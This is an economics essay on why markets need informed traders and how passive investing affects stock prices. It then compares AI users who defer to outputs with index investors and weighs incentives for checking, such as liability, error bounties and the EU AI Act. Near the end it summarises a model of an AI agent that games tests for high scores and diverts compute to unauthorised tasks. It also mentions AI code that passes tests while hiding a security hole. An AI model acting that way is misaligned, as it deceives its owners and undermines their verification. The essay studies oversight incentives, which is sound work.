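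Breugem (2026), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, traces the model's need for noise to its assumption that traders' risk aversion doesn't depend on their wealth. Imagine a security that is initially equally likely to pay $1 or nothing, and three equally wealthy groups of traders with independent evidence about which it will be. If the traders have one common type of risk aversion that falls with wealth, the price is the average of the groups' probabilities, at least before anyone learns from the price. If all three groups put the chance of a payout at 60%, the price is $0.60, and their combined evidence implies a chance of 77%. If one group puts it at 90% and the others at 45%, the price is also $0.60, but the combined evidence implies 86%. Traders can't tell these cases apart from the price, even though there is no noise. Under Grossman and Stiglitz's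 assumption, they could, because the prices would be $0.60 and about $0.65.

Breugem's numerical solutions show that prices still don't reveal all information when traders also learn from them, so research keeps some value. In the calculations where traders don't learn from prices, the loss of information is about 1% when the groups are alike, but reaches 60% when the boldest traders have by far the worst information.

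Traders may also want information that a price can't reveal. *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Vives, 2014) models banks that bid for cash from a central bank. Each bank's valuation depends partly on market conditions and partly on its own needs. The price can reveal everything the other banks know about market conditions, and a bank will still pay to learn about its own needs. Both hold only if the banks' valuations aren't too closely correlated. If all the banks value the cash for the same reasons, the original paradox returns.

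These objections weaken the claim that markets can't exist without noise, but they do less to weaken the simpler claim that people need a private reason to pay for information. In Breugem's model that reason is trading profit, while in Muendler's and Vives's models it is that people can use the information in their own plans.

### What the self-correction depends on

The offset is exact only if new researchers are as capable as the old ones and pay no more for research. Suppose half of the informed traders retire and any replacement would have to pay $100 instead of $50. Newcomers would join only until the value of research fell to $100. The informed share would recover to 19% instead of 29%, and informativeness to 0.78 instead of 0.895. Different attitudes to risk matter less, since Grossman and Stiglitz report that their main results survive if some traders are more risk-averse than others.

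The model also assumes there is only one thing to learn, which Diamond and Verrecchia compare to a private weather forecast that anyone can buy. All informed traders know the same θ, so one trader's research substitutes for another's, and each has less reason to do it when others already have.

When a share's value depends on several things, one person's research can make another's more valuable. Goldstein and Yang (2015), in *Information Diversity and Complementarities in Trading and Information Acquisition*, study a share whose value depends on two factors, which different traders research. Trading on information about one factor reduces the risk of trading on information about the other, which encourages research into both. Conversely, if the people who study a drug company's patents gave up, those who study its sales might face more risk and do less research too. A loss of researchers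 could therefore spread instead of attracting replacements.

The model also assumes that uninformed traders know exactly what prices reveal. Eyster, Rabin and Vayanos (2019), in *Financial markets where traders neglect the informational content of prices*, model traders who underestimate how much a price reflects other people's information. These traders generate more trade than fully rational ones because they keep relying on their own information when the price should make them reconsider.

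Reading prices well may take effort. *Costly Interpretation of Asset Prices* (Vives, Yang and Mondria, 2017) models traders who misread prices partly because a common mood affects them all, and their mistakes add noise. With effort, they can become better at resisting the mood. Sometimes this is worth more to each trader when others have done it too, so the same market can settle at either a high or a low level of skill. A market stuck at the low level would not correct itself as Grossman and Stiglitz describe, because each trader would have the least reason to improve when few others had.

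The result can also change when traders use an algorithm to interpret prices. *Equilibrium Information Aggregation under Machine Learning* (Ellis, Piccione and Zhang, 2026) studies traders who use a Chow–Liu tree, which simplifies a large set of data by keeping only the strongest links between pairs of variables. Each trader has private signals about a share and sees its price. If the price followed the share's value too closely, the algorithm would link every private signal to the price instead of to the value. Traders would then ignore their signals, and the price would have no private information to reflect. The equilibrium price is therefore less informative than it would be with perfectly rational traders, even when almost no noise remains. Private information remains useful to traders, so the paradox doesn't arise.

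Even perfectly rational traders might not reach the Grossman–Stiglitz equilibrium. Pálvölgyi and Venter prove that it is the only one in which the price changes smoothly with news and supply, but they also construct others in which the price jumps. In some of these, the price reveals θ almost perfectly despite the noise, which removes the reason to pay for research.

Self-correction in the model depends most on the assumption that people profit privately from knowing more. A trader who discovers that a share is worth $5 more than its price can buy it without persuading anyone else, and the profit is largest when few others have noticed. Index funds hold shares without researching them, so their growth lets economists test whether this profit attracts enough other researchers. If informed traders had to give most of their gains to others, the effect in the model would be the same as making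 research more expensive, and prices would be less informative.

An informed trader's profit also differs from the public benefit, because part of it comes from people who know less. Grossman and Stiglitz left open whether society is better off with more informative prices. In *The Allocation of Talent to Financial Trading versus Entrepreneurship*, Arnold and Zelzner extend the model to people who can either trade or start businesses that create output and jobs. They find that trading tends to attract too much talent, so a market can pay for more research than society needs.

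## What passive investing has done to stock prices

An index fund buys the shares in an index, such as the S&P 500, in fixed proportions, so its investors rely on prices shaped by other people's research. Index funds held 0.44% of the US stock market in 1993, according to figures quoted in Powell's *How much passive investing is too much?*, and they have grown enormously since. In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, new researchers would fully replace any who switched to index funds. Real markets seem to correct themselves largely, but probably not completely.

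### How large the passive share is

Index funds held 19% of the value of US stocks at the end of 2025, up from 11% in 2015, according to the Investment Company Institute's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book*. Actively managed stock funds held 11%, down from 18%. The rest belonged to individuals, hedge funds, pension funds, insurers and others.

That count leaves out investors who track an index without using an index fund. A pension fund may buy the index's shares directly, and some managers who call themselves active hold nearly the same shares as an index. *The passive ownership share is double what you think it is* (Chinco and Sammon, 2024) estimated the total from trading on the days when indexes change. When a company joins an index, everyone who tracks the index has to buy its shares. If the company makes up 0.1% of the index and trackers buy $1 billion of its shares, about $1 trillion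 must be tracking the index. By this method, passive investors held 33.5% of the US market in 2021, when index funds held 16%.

*Passive Ownership and Price Informativeness* (Sammon, 2022) gives the example of Lumentum Holdings, which moved in June 2020 from the Russell 2000, an index of smaller US companies, to the Russell 1000, an index of the largest. Exchange-traded funds that followed these indexes needed to trade 2.5 million Lumentum shares on the day of the move. Beyond those trades and the stock's usual volume, another 8.6 million shares changed hands. Traders had little time to inflate these figures by reselling the same shares, because at least three-quarters of that day's trading took place in the final minute or at the close, compared with less than a quarter on ordinary days.

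Passive investors can also be identified by their behaviour. *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?* (Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche, 2025) treats an institution as passive if its holdings barely respond to prices. Apollo Academy (2024) reports that the passive share by this measure was 41% in 2020. Outside the United States, the share is harder to estimate because much of the index money there comes from funds in other countries, as *The Global Rise of Index-Based Ownership of Firms* (2026) points out.

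Even the highest of these figures understates how many investors do no research. Someone who buys shares because a friend recommended them isn't passive, but adds no more information to the price than an index fund does.

### Less information before earnings reports

If investors have researched a company well, its share price should move towards the right level before each quarterly earnings report, and the report should contain few surprises. Sammon used this idea to study US stocks from 1990 to 2018. In the final version of the paper, published in *Management Science* in 2025, Sammon concludes that 30 years of growth in passive ownership reduced the information in prices before earnings announcements by about a quarter of its average level. This reduction is about one-sixth of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with the ordinary differences between stocks and between quarters.

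In the 2022 version, when a stock's passive ownership was 15 percentage points higher, the days when the company reported earnings accounted for 5.9 percentage points more of its volatility over the year. Across the market, the share of volatility from earnings days rose by about 15 points between the 1990s and the 2010s, so passive investing might explain two-fifths of the rise. A stock with 15 points more passive ownership also had about 1.7 fewer analysts following it; the average was 8.6.

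Because stocks that index funds own heavily may differ from other stocks in many ways, Sammon also compared companies that changed index with similar companies that didn't. Joining the S&P 500 raised passive ownership by about 1.3 percentage points. Dropping from the Russell 1000 to the Russell 2000 raised it by about 1 percentage point, because a company near the border goes from being one of the smallest in its index to one of the largest. Prices became less informative after both kinds of change.

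The S&P 500 result seems too large. Applied to a 15-point rise in passive ownership, it implies that earnings days' share of volatility should have risen by 28 points, almost twice the actual rise. Joining the S&P 500 probably changes other things about a stock besides who owns it. The Russell result is closer to the estimate from ordinary differences between stocks.

### Less research without less efficient prices

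In *On Index Investing*, Coles, Heath and Ringgenberg (2022) also studied companies that moved between the two Russell indexes from 2007 to 2016, but reached a different conclusion. A move to the Russell 2000 raised index funds' ownership by about 2% of the company's value and lowered active funds' ownership by a similar amount. People then researched the company less. Google searches for it fell by 3.8%, views of its filings on the US securities regulator's website by 14.1%, and the number of analyst reports by 10.8%.

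Yet prices were no less efficient on any of three tests. One compared price swings over shorter and longer periods, which shows whether past price moves predict later ones. Another looked for drift, which is when a price keeps moving in the same direction for weeks after an earnings report. The third looked for known patterns of mispricing. Coles and colleagues conclude that investors kept researching wherever it was profitable, which was enough to keep prices as efficient as before.

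The two studies looked at nearly the same events, so the difference in their results probably comes from what they measured. Suppose that a company's latest earnings justify a price 5% higher, and consider three ways for the price to get there:

| | Rise before the report | Rise on the day | Rise over the next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well researched in advance | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Little researched, quick reaction | 1% | 4% | 0% |
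| Little researched, slow reaction | 1% | 2% | 2% |

If passive investing moves a stock from the first row to the second, investors know less before the report, and Sammon's measures get worse. The tests Coles and colleagues used would show no change, because nobody could have predicted the price jump on the day of the report and no drift follows it.

Liang and Hu (2026) found that after companies joined the S&P 500, managers disclosed more, prices reacted more strongly to earnings reports, and prices drifted less afterward. This resembles a move from the third row to the second. They count it as a gain in efficiency. A strong reaction on the day of the report can therefore mean either that investors did too little research beforehand or that they understood the news faster.

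Coles and colleagues could also have missed a small effect. They calculate that their tests could reliably detect changes of one-sixth to one-third of a standard deviation, which they consider fairly small. But Sammon attributes a change of one-sixth of a standard deviation to three decades of growth in passive ownership. If that growth was about 15 points and each point did equal damage, a 2-point rise would cause a change of about 2% of a standard deviation, far too small for these tests to detect. The comparison is loose because the studies used different measures. Still, a much larger rise could have an effect even if a 2-point rise showed none.

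### How much the remaining investors make up for

Haddad and colleagues tried to measure the self-correction directly by looking at how strongly investors respond to prices, which economists call the elasticity of demand. An investor with high elasticity buys many more shares when the price drops. An index fund has an elasticity of zero. If active investors leave, the market's elasticity falls unless those who remain respond more strongly than before.

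Haddad and colleagues used the holdings of US institutions over about 20 years. The same institution faces different rivals in different stocks, so they could compare how it traded among responsive and unresponsive rivals. Institutions traded more aggressively when their rivals were less responsive. In the 2024 version of the paper, they estimate that an investor's own elasticity rises by about 3 when the market's elasticity falls by 1.

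A simplified version of their model shows what that implies. Suppose active investors own a share A of the market and all behave alike, and let E be the elasticity of the market as a whole. Each active investor's elasticity is 1 − 3E. Passive investors contribute nothing, so

E = A(1 − 3E), which gives E = A/(1 + 3A)

If everyone is active, E is 0.25. If active investing then falls by 32%, as Haddad and colleagues estimate it did over the 20 years, the remaining investors raise their own elasticity from 0.25 to about 0.33, and the market's elasticity falls to about 0.22. That is a drop of just over 10%, compared with 32% if nobody had reacted. The full model, which allows for differences between investors, gives a drop of 11%. The remaining investors therefore made up for about two-thirds of the loss.

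The researchers found a similar result when they examined how the elasticity of individual stocks changed as passive ownership rose, including when passive ownership rose because a stock had joined an index. They suggest several reasons why active investors don't fully offset the loss of elasticity. Investors may need new information to profit from a new opportunity, a fund's rules may forbid the trade, and some investors lack the skill or incentive to make it.

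Elasticity measures how strongly investors trade against a price change, whatever caused it, so an 11% fall in elasticity doesn't mean that prices contain 11% less information. But Haddad and colleagues found that prices were less informative and more volatile in stocks with less elastic demand, so the fall probably does some harm.

### Single companies and the whole market

Ford's share price can be right relative to General Motors' even if the whole stock market is too high. Bond and García (2021), in *The equilibrium consequences of indexing*, argue that as index funds get cheaper, the accuracy of relative prices and the accuracy of the market's overall level move in opposite directions.

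In this model, the least informed stock pickers switch to index funds. Those who keep trading individual stocks are then better informed on average, so the prices of companies relative to one another become more accurate. Cheap index funds also attract people who previously owned no shares and know little about them. These people buy and sell the whole index at once, which adds the same noise to every company's price and makes the overall level of the market less accurate.

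Both changes reinforce themselves. Poorly informed stock pickers do best when trading against other poorly informed people. When some of them leave, the rest lose more often to well-informed traders, and more of them switch to index funds. Bond and García also describe a model by Baruch and Zhang with nearly the opposite result, in which prices become less informative about individual companies and stay equally informative about the market as a whole. The results differ partly because Baruch and Zhang assume that prices would reflect everything traders know if nobody indexed.

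Money flowing into index funds may also distort relative prices. Powell summarises *Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms* (Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng, 2025), which covers S&P 500 companies from 1996 to 2020. When quarterly flows into funds tracking the index were one standard deviation higher, the 10 largest companies beat the index by 0.69%, and the 200 largest by 0.15%. The economists calculate that the growth of passive investing made a company that stayed among the 50 largest throughout rise 29% more than the index. Their theoretical model produces a gap of at most 4%. They attribute part of the difference to effects that coincide with the flows and can later reverse, so the lasting effect is probably smaller than 29%.

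### Why prices can become more informative

Passive ownership could also encourage research, according to *More Risk, More Information* (Buss and Sundaresan, 2020). Index funds hold a company's shares whatever the price, which leaves active investors with fewer shares to hold and less risk to bear. The company can therefore raise money more cheaply, so it invests more in risky projects and its future profits become harder to predict. This makes research into those profits more valuable, so active investors do more of it.

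In an earlier draft, Buss and Sundaresan tested the prediction on more than 23,000 companies in 40 countries between 2000 and 2016. They measured informativeness by how well a company's share price predicted its later earnings. They divided US companies into fifths by the share that passive investors owned, from under 2% in the lowest fifth to about 35% in the highest. Prices predicted earnings better in each fifth than in the one below it. The pattern held among companies of similar size, and among those with similar levels of active ownership.

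This correlation can't show that passive investors made the prices more informative, because companies with many passive owners may just be easier to analyse. The paper's definition of passive ownership also covers institutions that trade rarely and hold many stocks, some of which do research.

If the theory is right, Sammon's findings are harder to interpret, because riskier companies produce bigger news, and their prices would move more on earnings days even if investors had done as much research as before. Measuring volatility on earnings days as a share of the whole year's reduces this problem, but doesn't remove it if the extra risk shows up mainly in earnings.

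In the later version of the theory, prices across the whole market become more informative if index funds replace uninformed active investors, and less informative if they replace informed ones. Bond and García predict that the least informed will switch first. Sammon found a decline in analyst coverage, as did Coles and colleagues, which suggests that some research disappears as well, although part of it may have duplicated what others already knew.

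*The Value of Information* (2026) cites studies in which stock prices have become better at predicting earnings since the 1960s, especially for large, fast-growing companies. Passive investing grew during much of that time, but so did computing power and the supply of data. Any harm from passive investing hasn't outweighed the benefits of these other changes, but prices might have improved even more without it.

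### When active investors become fewer and larger

The number of active investors may matter, as well as how much money they control. Xiong, Yang and Zheng (2024), in *Institutional Ownership Concentration and Informational Efficiency*, studied US companies from 1980 to 2022. They measured concentration by adding up the squares of each active institution's share of the money that all such institutions manage. A hundred institutions of equal size would score 1%, and 50 would score 2%. In years when the score was one percentage point higher, the ability of share prices to predict earnings was lower by 25.7% of its average level.

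That estimate rests on a few dozen yearly observations, and many other things changed over the same decades. Mergers provide better evidence. When two active institutions merged, the prices of stocks that both had owned lost more informativeness than the prices of stocks that only one had owned. Each merger left the same money in the market but put it under one manager instead of two.

Xiong and colleagues found signs of two causes. Large investors trade cautiously because their own orders move the price, so their trades reveal less of what they know. Small investors focus their limited research on the largest companies. As concentration rose, downloads of official filings shifted toward large companies.

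### Whether there is a threshold

None of these empirical studies finds a passive share at which prices stop carrying information. They couldn't easily have found one, because passive ownership hasn't been high enough. Buss and Sundaresan cite 2017 figures in which passive ownership of the companies in an index of 3,000 US companies ranged from almost zero to 36.6%. Estimates of the share of the US market recently held by non-passive investors range from 59% to 81%. That share was enough to keep prices broadly informative and to offset about two-thirds of the lost elasticity, but this doesn't show what would happen if non-passive investors held only 20%.

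Some theoretical models contain a tipping point. Top Traders Unplugged's *How Passive Investing Is Changing the Way Markets Work* describes one in which the market's stabilising force becomes too weak to contain volatility once the passive share exceeds about 65%. LeCompte's *Mindless Market?* summarises a March 2026 model by Green, Krishnan and Sturm in which active investors may stop resisting wrong prices once the passive share passes a certain level. The threshold in this second model is an assumption about how investors behave, and its baseline is US data from 1926 to 1994, when passive investing was too small to test that assumption.

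The simplified elasticity formula has no such cliff. If it held at every level of active ownership, the market's elasticity would fall slowly at first and then faster:

| Share of the market that is active | Market elasticity, as a share of its level with no passive investors |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 68% | 89% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 25% | 57% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 5% | 17% |

Losing the first half of active investors reduces the market's elasticity by a fifth, while going from 10% to 5% active investors nearly halves the remaining elasticity. The lower rows extrapolate far beyond the data and rely on the assumption that the last few investors could keep responding more and more strongly without running out of money or willingness to take risks.

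Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Acadian, argues that prices depend on how much money well-informed people can trade with and how good their incentives are, rather than on the passive share. In a 2026 essay that Powell describes, Lamont compares the US market of 1970, worth $100 billion and entirely active, with an imaginary version of the 2024 market, worth $36 trillion and 99.7% passive. Active investors hold about $100 billion in both. Lamont concludes that prices need not fail at any passive share below 100%.

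Lamont adds that if indexing had driven out informed investors, those who remain should find it easier to beat the market, and they don't. In 2025, 79% of active funds that invest in large US companies did worse than the S&P 500. This is weak evidence, because many active funds may never have been well informed, and the year's biggest gains went to a few very large companies.

Lamont's comparison also holds only if passive investors don't trade. If they tried to add 1% to their holdings in the imaginary market, they would have to buy about $360 billion of shares from active investors who owned about $100 billion. Prices would have to rise steeply, however well informed the sellers were.

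## Whether the market comparison holds for AI oversight

As index funds grew, the remaining active investors responded more strongly to prices and offset about two-thirds of the lost elasticity. They could profit from mispriced shares. People who check AI outputs might similarly compensate for people who defer to AI, but only if they are comparably rewarded for finding errors.

### How the parts correspond

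A share price and an AI's answer both give people the benefit of research they didn't do themselves.

| Stock market | AI use |
|---|---|
| Share price | AI output |
| Informed trader, who pays for research | Checker, who spends time testing the output |
| Index investor, who accepts the price | Deferring user, who accepts the output |
| Trading profit | Reward for finding an error |
| Price informativeness | Accuracy of the output |

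But the rewards are very different. A trader who finds that a share is worth $5 more than its price can buy 1,000 shares and make up to $5,000. A lawyer who finds that an AI has invented a court case can delete it from one brief and may avoid embarrassment, but earns nothing from the other people who received the same invented case.

Suppose 1,000 people use the same AI answer, which has a 5% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, each of them loses $10. A check that is certain to reveal any error costs $20. The check is worth $500 to the group but only $0.50 to each user, so no user has a financial reason to pay for it alone.

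A trader's discovery also spreads without further effort, because buying the share pushes its price up and people who did no research then see a more accurate price. When a lawyer deletes a case that the AI invented, the AI doesn't change, so the next lawyer who asks may get the same case. The lawyer could report the error to the developer, but that takes time and usually earns nothing. Corrections do spread in some shared work. If a programmer fixes AI-written code in a library that thousands of programs use, those programs can all get the fix in the next update, but the programmer still doesn't receive a share of the losses avoided.

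The market also rewards research more when fewer traders do it. In the earlier example of the Grossman–Stiglitz model, the value of research rose from $50 to $139 when half of the informed traders left, which attracted replacements. But if half the people who check an AI's answer stop, the answer is still just as likely to be wrong, and a check is still worth $0.50 to each user. Checking would become more valuable only if less checking made later answers worse.

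### What a moving price does

Models of copying show why it matters that a price moves. An informational cascade occurs when people sensibly ignore their own evidence and copy those who chose before them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year.

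In the simplest version, adopting costs 0.5 and is worth either 1 or 0, with equal probability. Each person has private evidence that is right, say, 70% of the time. People see what everyone before them chose, but not the evidence behind those choices.

The first person follows their own evidence. The second person makes the same choice if their evidence agrees with it, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If the first two both adopt, the third person should adopt too, even if their own evidence is against it, because there is still a 57% chance that adopting is right. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third person's choice and is in the same position, as is everyone after that. If the first two make different choices, the third person is in the same position as the first.

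If a is the accuracy of each person's evidence, the chance that a long line of people settles on the wrong choice is

(1 − a)(2 − a)/(2(1 − a + a²))

If each person's own evidence is right 70% of the time, a thousand people choosing in turn would settle on the right choice about 75% of the time, while a majority of nine people voting independently would be right about 90% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast the first case with one in which people can see one another's evidence, so that a long enough run of contrary evidence changes what they do.

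An AI's answer can start a cascade with the first reviewer. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and several reviewers approve or reject its answer in turn. Each reviewer's own judgement is right 70% of the time, independently of the AI and of the others. A reviewer who judges the answer to be wrong should still think it has a 63% chance of being right, and so approve it. The same is true of every later reviewer, so a hundred approvals add no evidence to the AI's answer. If the reviewers recorded their private judgements as well as their decisions, and the first two both judged the answer to be wrong, the chance that it was right would fall to 42%, which would justify rejecting it.

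A cascade rests on so little evidence that a small amount of new public information can reverse it. One published test of an AI system could change the behaviour of thousands of users, even if most of them never run a test themselves.

In a market, a moving price can prevent a cascade from starting. *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) showed this for traders who are uncertain only about how an event affects an asset's value. For example, a security might pay either $1 or nothing, with a dealer who always sets the price equal to the chance of a payout, given the trades so far. Each trader's evidence is again right 70% of the time.

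| Purchases so far | Price | Value to a trader with good news | Value to a trader with bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.50 | $0.70 | $0.30 |
| 1 | $0.70 | $0.84 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $0.84 | $0.93 | $0.70 |
| 3 | $0.93 | $0.97 | $0.84 |

After two purchases, a trader with bad news thinks the security is worth $0.70, but it costs $0.84, so the trader sells. In every row, traders with good news buy and traders with bad news sell, so each trade reveals the trader's evidence and the price gradually approaches the security's true value. In the cascade model, adopting still costs 0.5 after two people have adopted, so the third person copies them.

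The protection isn't complete. Avery and Zemsky found that traders can herd when they are also unsure whether anything has happened to change an asset's value. This need not distort prices, because prices respond less to trades that reveal little. But if traders are also unsure how good other people's information is, herding can misprice the asset for a while.

An AI's answer has no price that rises as more people accept it, so widespread acceptance does not make disagreeing more profitable. AI use therefore resembles the cascade model more closely than the market, at least where people see one another's decisions but not their reasons.

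### Copying in a changing world

In the cascade model, the right answer never changes. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Rogers (1988) modelled copying when the right answer does change, using an imaginary animal, the snerdwump, whose best behaviour depends on its environment. Some snerdwumps investigate the environment themselves, which takes effort but always gives the right answer. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which takes no effort but may give an out-of-date answer.

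Let x be the share of copiers, u the chance in each generation that a disturbance makes old information worthless, and c the cost of individual learning as a share of the benefit of behaving correctly. An individual learner gains 1 − c. A copier gains

(1 − x)(1 − u)/(1 − x(1 − u))

A gain of 1 means always behaving correctly at no cost, and 0 means doing no better than guessing. With c at 0.4 and u at 0.1, the gains are:

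| Share who copy | Gain to a copier | Gain to an individual learner | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 83% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

Copying spreads as long as copiers do better than learners, and stops spreading when 83% of the animals copy. At that point the average gain is 0.60, the same as if copying were impossible. This result is now known as Rogers' paradox. Slower environmental change wouldn't help in the long run, because more animals would copy until the advantage disappeared again. The population would do better if only half copied, but each animal gains by switching to copying and bears little of the harm this does to everyone else's information.

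Rogers' model has no prices or trading profits, yet some individual learning survives. When too many animals copy, their information becomes outdated, and animals that learn for themselves do better. Natural selection then reduces the copying, because animals with outdated information leave fewer descendants. AI users could correct themselves in a similar way if the AI's answers became worse because too few people were finding things out. But they would have to notice the decline and suffer from it personally, and a company that gets slightly worse advice from an AI each year may not notice.

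*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI to a similar model. It simulates 1,000 people who can learn alone, copy another person, or copy an AI that continually learns from the whole population. Learning alone succeeds about 63% of the time after allowing for the penalty the model attaches to it. The population settles at about 58% of people behaving correctly, with or without the AI. Making the penalty for learning from the AI smaller than the penalty for learning from other people doesn't change this.

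Withholding the AI whenever people could expect to do better by learning alone did not help either, although they used it much less. Looking at the AI's answer and then learning alone if it was wrong did help. If the AI's answer is right 58% of the time and learning alone works 63% of the time, someone who can fall back on learning alone succeeds 84% of the time. The benefit was smaller when the simulated world changed very quickly.

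That strategy works so well partly because the simulated people always recognise a wrong answer. Real people often don't. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians gave up right answers for an AI's wrong ones. The simulation therefore shows how much a good check could help, but not how often people would make one.

Collins and colleagues also let the AI learn directly from the world, as an AI agent does when it runs code or an experiment. When this learning took few resources and usually succeeded, the population did substantially better even if people accepted the AI's answers uncritically. When the AI often drew the wrong conclusion, the population did worse unless people evaluated its answers. An AI that tests its own answers can weaken the paradox, but people need a way to tell whether its tests are good.

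### What could replace trading profit

**Liability** makes the person or firm that relies on a wrong output pay for the damage. In the earlier example of a $2 check, a checker who bore a fifth of the loss would check only when the AI's error rate was above 2%. Full liability would lower that threshold to 0.4%, the rate above which a check is worth its cost when everyone's losses are counted. But a court can't award damages for an error nobody discovers, so if half of the errors stay hidden, the threshold rises to 0.8%. A firm that could not afford a large payout would also have too little reason to prevent the damage.

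Insurers might help by charging less to firms that verify more. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* describes a related idea from the economist Christian Catalini, who expects companies to profit from "liability as a service" by understanding the risks of AI outputs and accepting responsibility for them. A company that sold this service would gain directly from finding errors before its customers did, which is close to a trader's incentive.

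**Error bounties** pay people for real mistakes they find. Unlike bonuses for planted errors, they become less attractive as the AI improves. If a check costs $20 and has a 0.1% chance of finding an error, the bounty must exceed $20,000 to make the check worthwhile.

Bounties can also change what other people infer. *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2025) models a series of firms that own machines of the same design, which may be faulty. The same reasoning applies to firms that all use one AI system. Each firm in turn receives private evidence that is right 75% of the time, and can pay for a test before deciding whether to keep the system or replace it. The test proves a fault half the time when there is one, and finds nothing if the system is sound. The right decision is worth 1 to a firm, a test costs 0.7, and proof of a fault earns a bounty of 2. Everyone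 sees the tests and their results.

| | Firms wrongly keep a faulty system | Firms wrongly replace a sound system | Average, if faults are as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test available | 7.7% | 30.8% | 19.2% |
| Test and bounty available | 14.2% | 0% | 7.1% |

The bounty reduces mistakes overall but makes it almost twice as likely that firms settle on keeping a faulty system. Without a test, a first firm that sees signs of a fault replaces the system, and the others copy it. With a bounty, the first firm tests the system before replacing it. If the test finds nothing, later firms put the chance of a fault at 60% instead of 75%. Two firms in a row with reassuring evidence are then enough to convince everyone else to keep the system.

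Whether this is an improvement depends on how much damage each mistake does. Leaving aside the cost of testing, the bounty does more harm than good if keeping a faulty system is more than about five times as damaging as replacing a sound one. That could easily be true of an AI system with a dangerous flaw.

A larger bounty doesn't always help. In another example, where tests cost 0.2 and private evidence is right two-thirds of the time, raising the bounty from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the chance of wrongly keeping a faulty system from 11.1% to 12.5%. A bounty above 1 lowers that chance to 6.3%. Cheredina and Lukyanov also show that if the sponsor pays for mistaken reports, firms may continue testing a sound system forever to collect the money. Someone therefore has to verify the reports before the sponsor pays for them.

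Rival firms have a reason to find one another's errors, because publicising a competitor's mistake may win them customers. This incentive is one of the closest substitutes for trading profit, though it mainly rewards finding embarrassing mistakes. Someone who found a serious fault in a listed company's AI could also bet against its shares. But most errors, such as one wrong figure in a report, are far too small to affect a share price or a customer's choice of supplier.

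*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* suggests, as a subject for future research, that firms' ability to switch between AI providers might discourage misbehaviour, but that weaknesses common to several providers could create a shared risk. The ability to switch discourages misbehaviour only if firms can tell which system is more reliable, so somebody still has to compare the systems. Competition can also discourage checking, since a firm that checks every output may release its product later than one that doesn't.

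Professional reputation gives people a reason to be careful, but it can also encourage them to agree with everyone else. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a model by Scharfstein and Stein in which managers copy earlier managers to appear capable. Similarly, a reviewer may find it safer to approve an AI output that colleagues have approved, because they would share the blame if it were wrong, whereas a reviewer who rejected a correct output might look incompetent alone.

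Credit for surprising discoveries has a different weakness, because it shrinks as a finding becomes more expected. Cheredina and Lukyanov model this with a bounty that falls as more people come to believe in a fault. In the example with tests costing 0.2, a fixed bounty of 0.5 produces an average error rate of 6.3%, while one that starts at 0.5 and falls produces a rate of 11.1%. Once most firms expect a fault, proving it earns too little credit to cover the cost of the test, so they sometimes abandon a sound system.

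Legal duties can require oversight even where it isn't profitable. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and to disregard, override or reverse its output. It also says they should remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, it requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

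These requirements do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed most of them a few days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

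Apart from the rule on biometric identification, Article 14 mostly concerns what overseers are able to do. An overseer may know about automation bias, have a button that overrides the system, and still approve every output without reading it because checking takes too long. The law would be a better substitute for trading profit if regulators measured how many errors overseers catch and penalised employers whose overseers catch too few.

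### Whether firms verify too little

Two economic models from 2026 reach different conclusions about how much checking firms will buy without such rules. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, from February, compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automation, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verification can fall. The gap is widest for long, complicated tasks that an AI can do cheaply but people can't afford to check.

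*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that in such cases it becomes rational for a firm to deploy AI without verifying its work. The firm keeps the savings, while others bear part of the risk. Its AI may satisfy every measure the firm uses but still fail to do what people wanted. For example, it may produce software that passes its tests but has a security hole. The paper calls the accumulated harm a "Trojan Horse" externality (an externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction). Its proposed remedies include liability for severe losses and public investment in the data and tools that verification needs.

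The November paper, *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an AI agent that divides computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a test to get a high score. The firm's owner loses the useful work that the agent neglects. The owner can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which makes gaming less rewarding for the agent.

Owners in this model may buy too much verification or too little. They may buy too much because each one ignores how its own verification affects wages. If every firm verifies more, AI agents do more useful work, firms compete harder for employees, and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable than each owner expected, which partly restores the agents' incentive to game the tests. The risk of a loss that hits all firms at once pushes owners toward buying too little.

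The disagreement comes mostly from who bears the loss. An owner whose AI wastes the firm's own computing capacity has a private reason to verify, as a trader does to research a share. A firm whose AI puts a security hole in other people's software has no such reason unless the law or its customers make it pay. In the November model, moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification also makes society better off when there is a shared risk, even where simply adding verification would not. Both papers therefore support spending more on verification relative to AI capacity when failures can spread.

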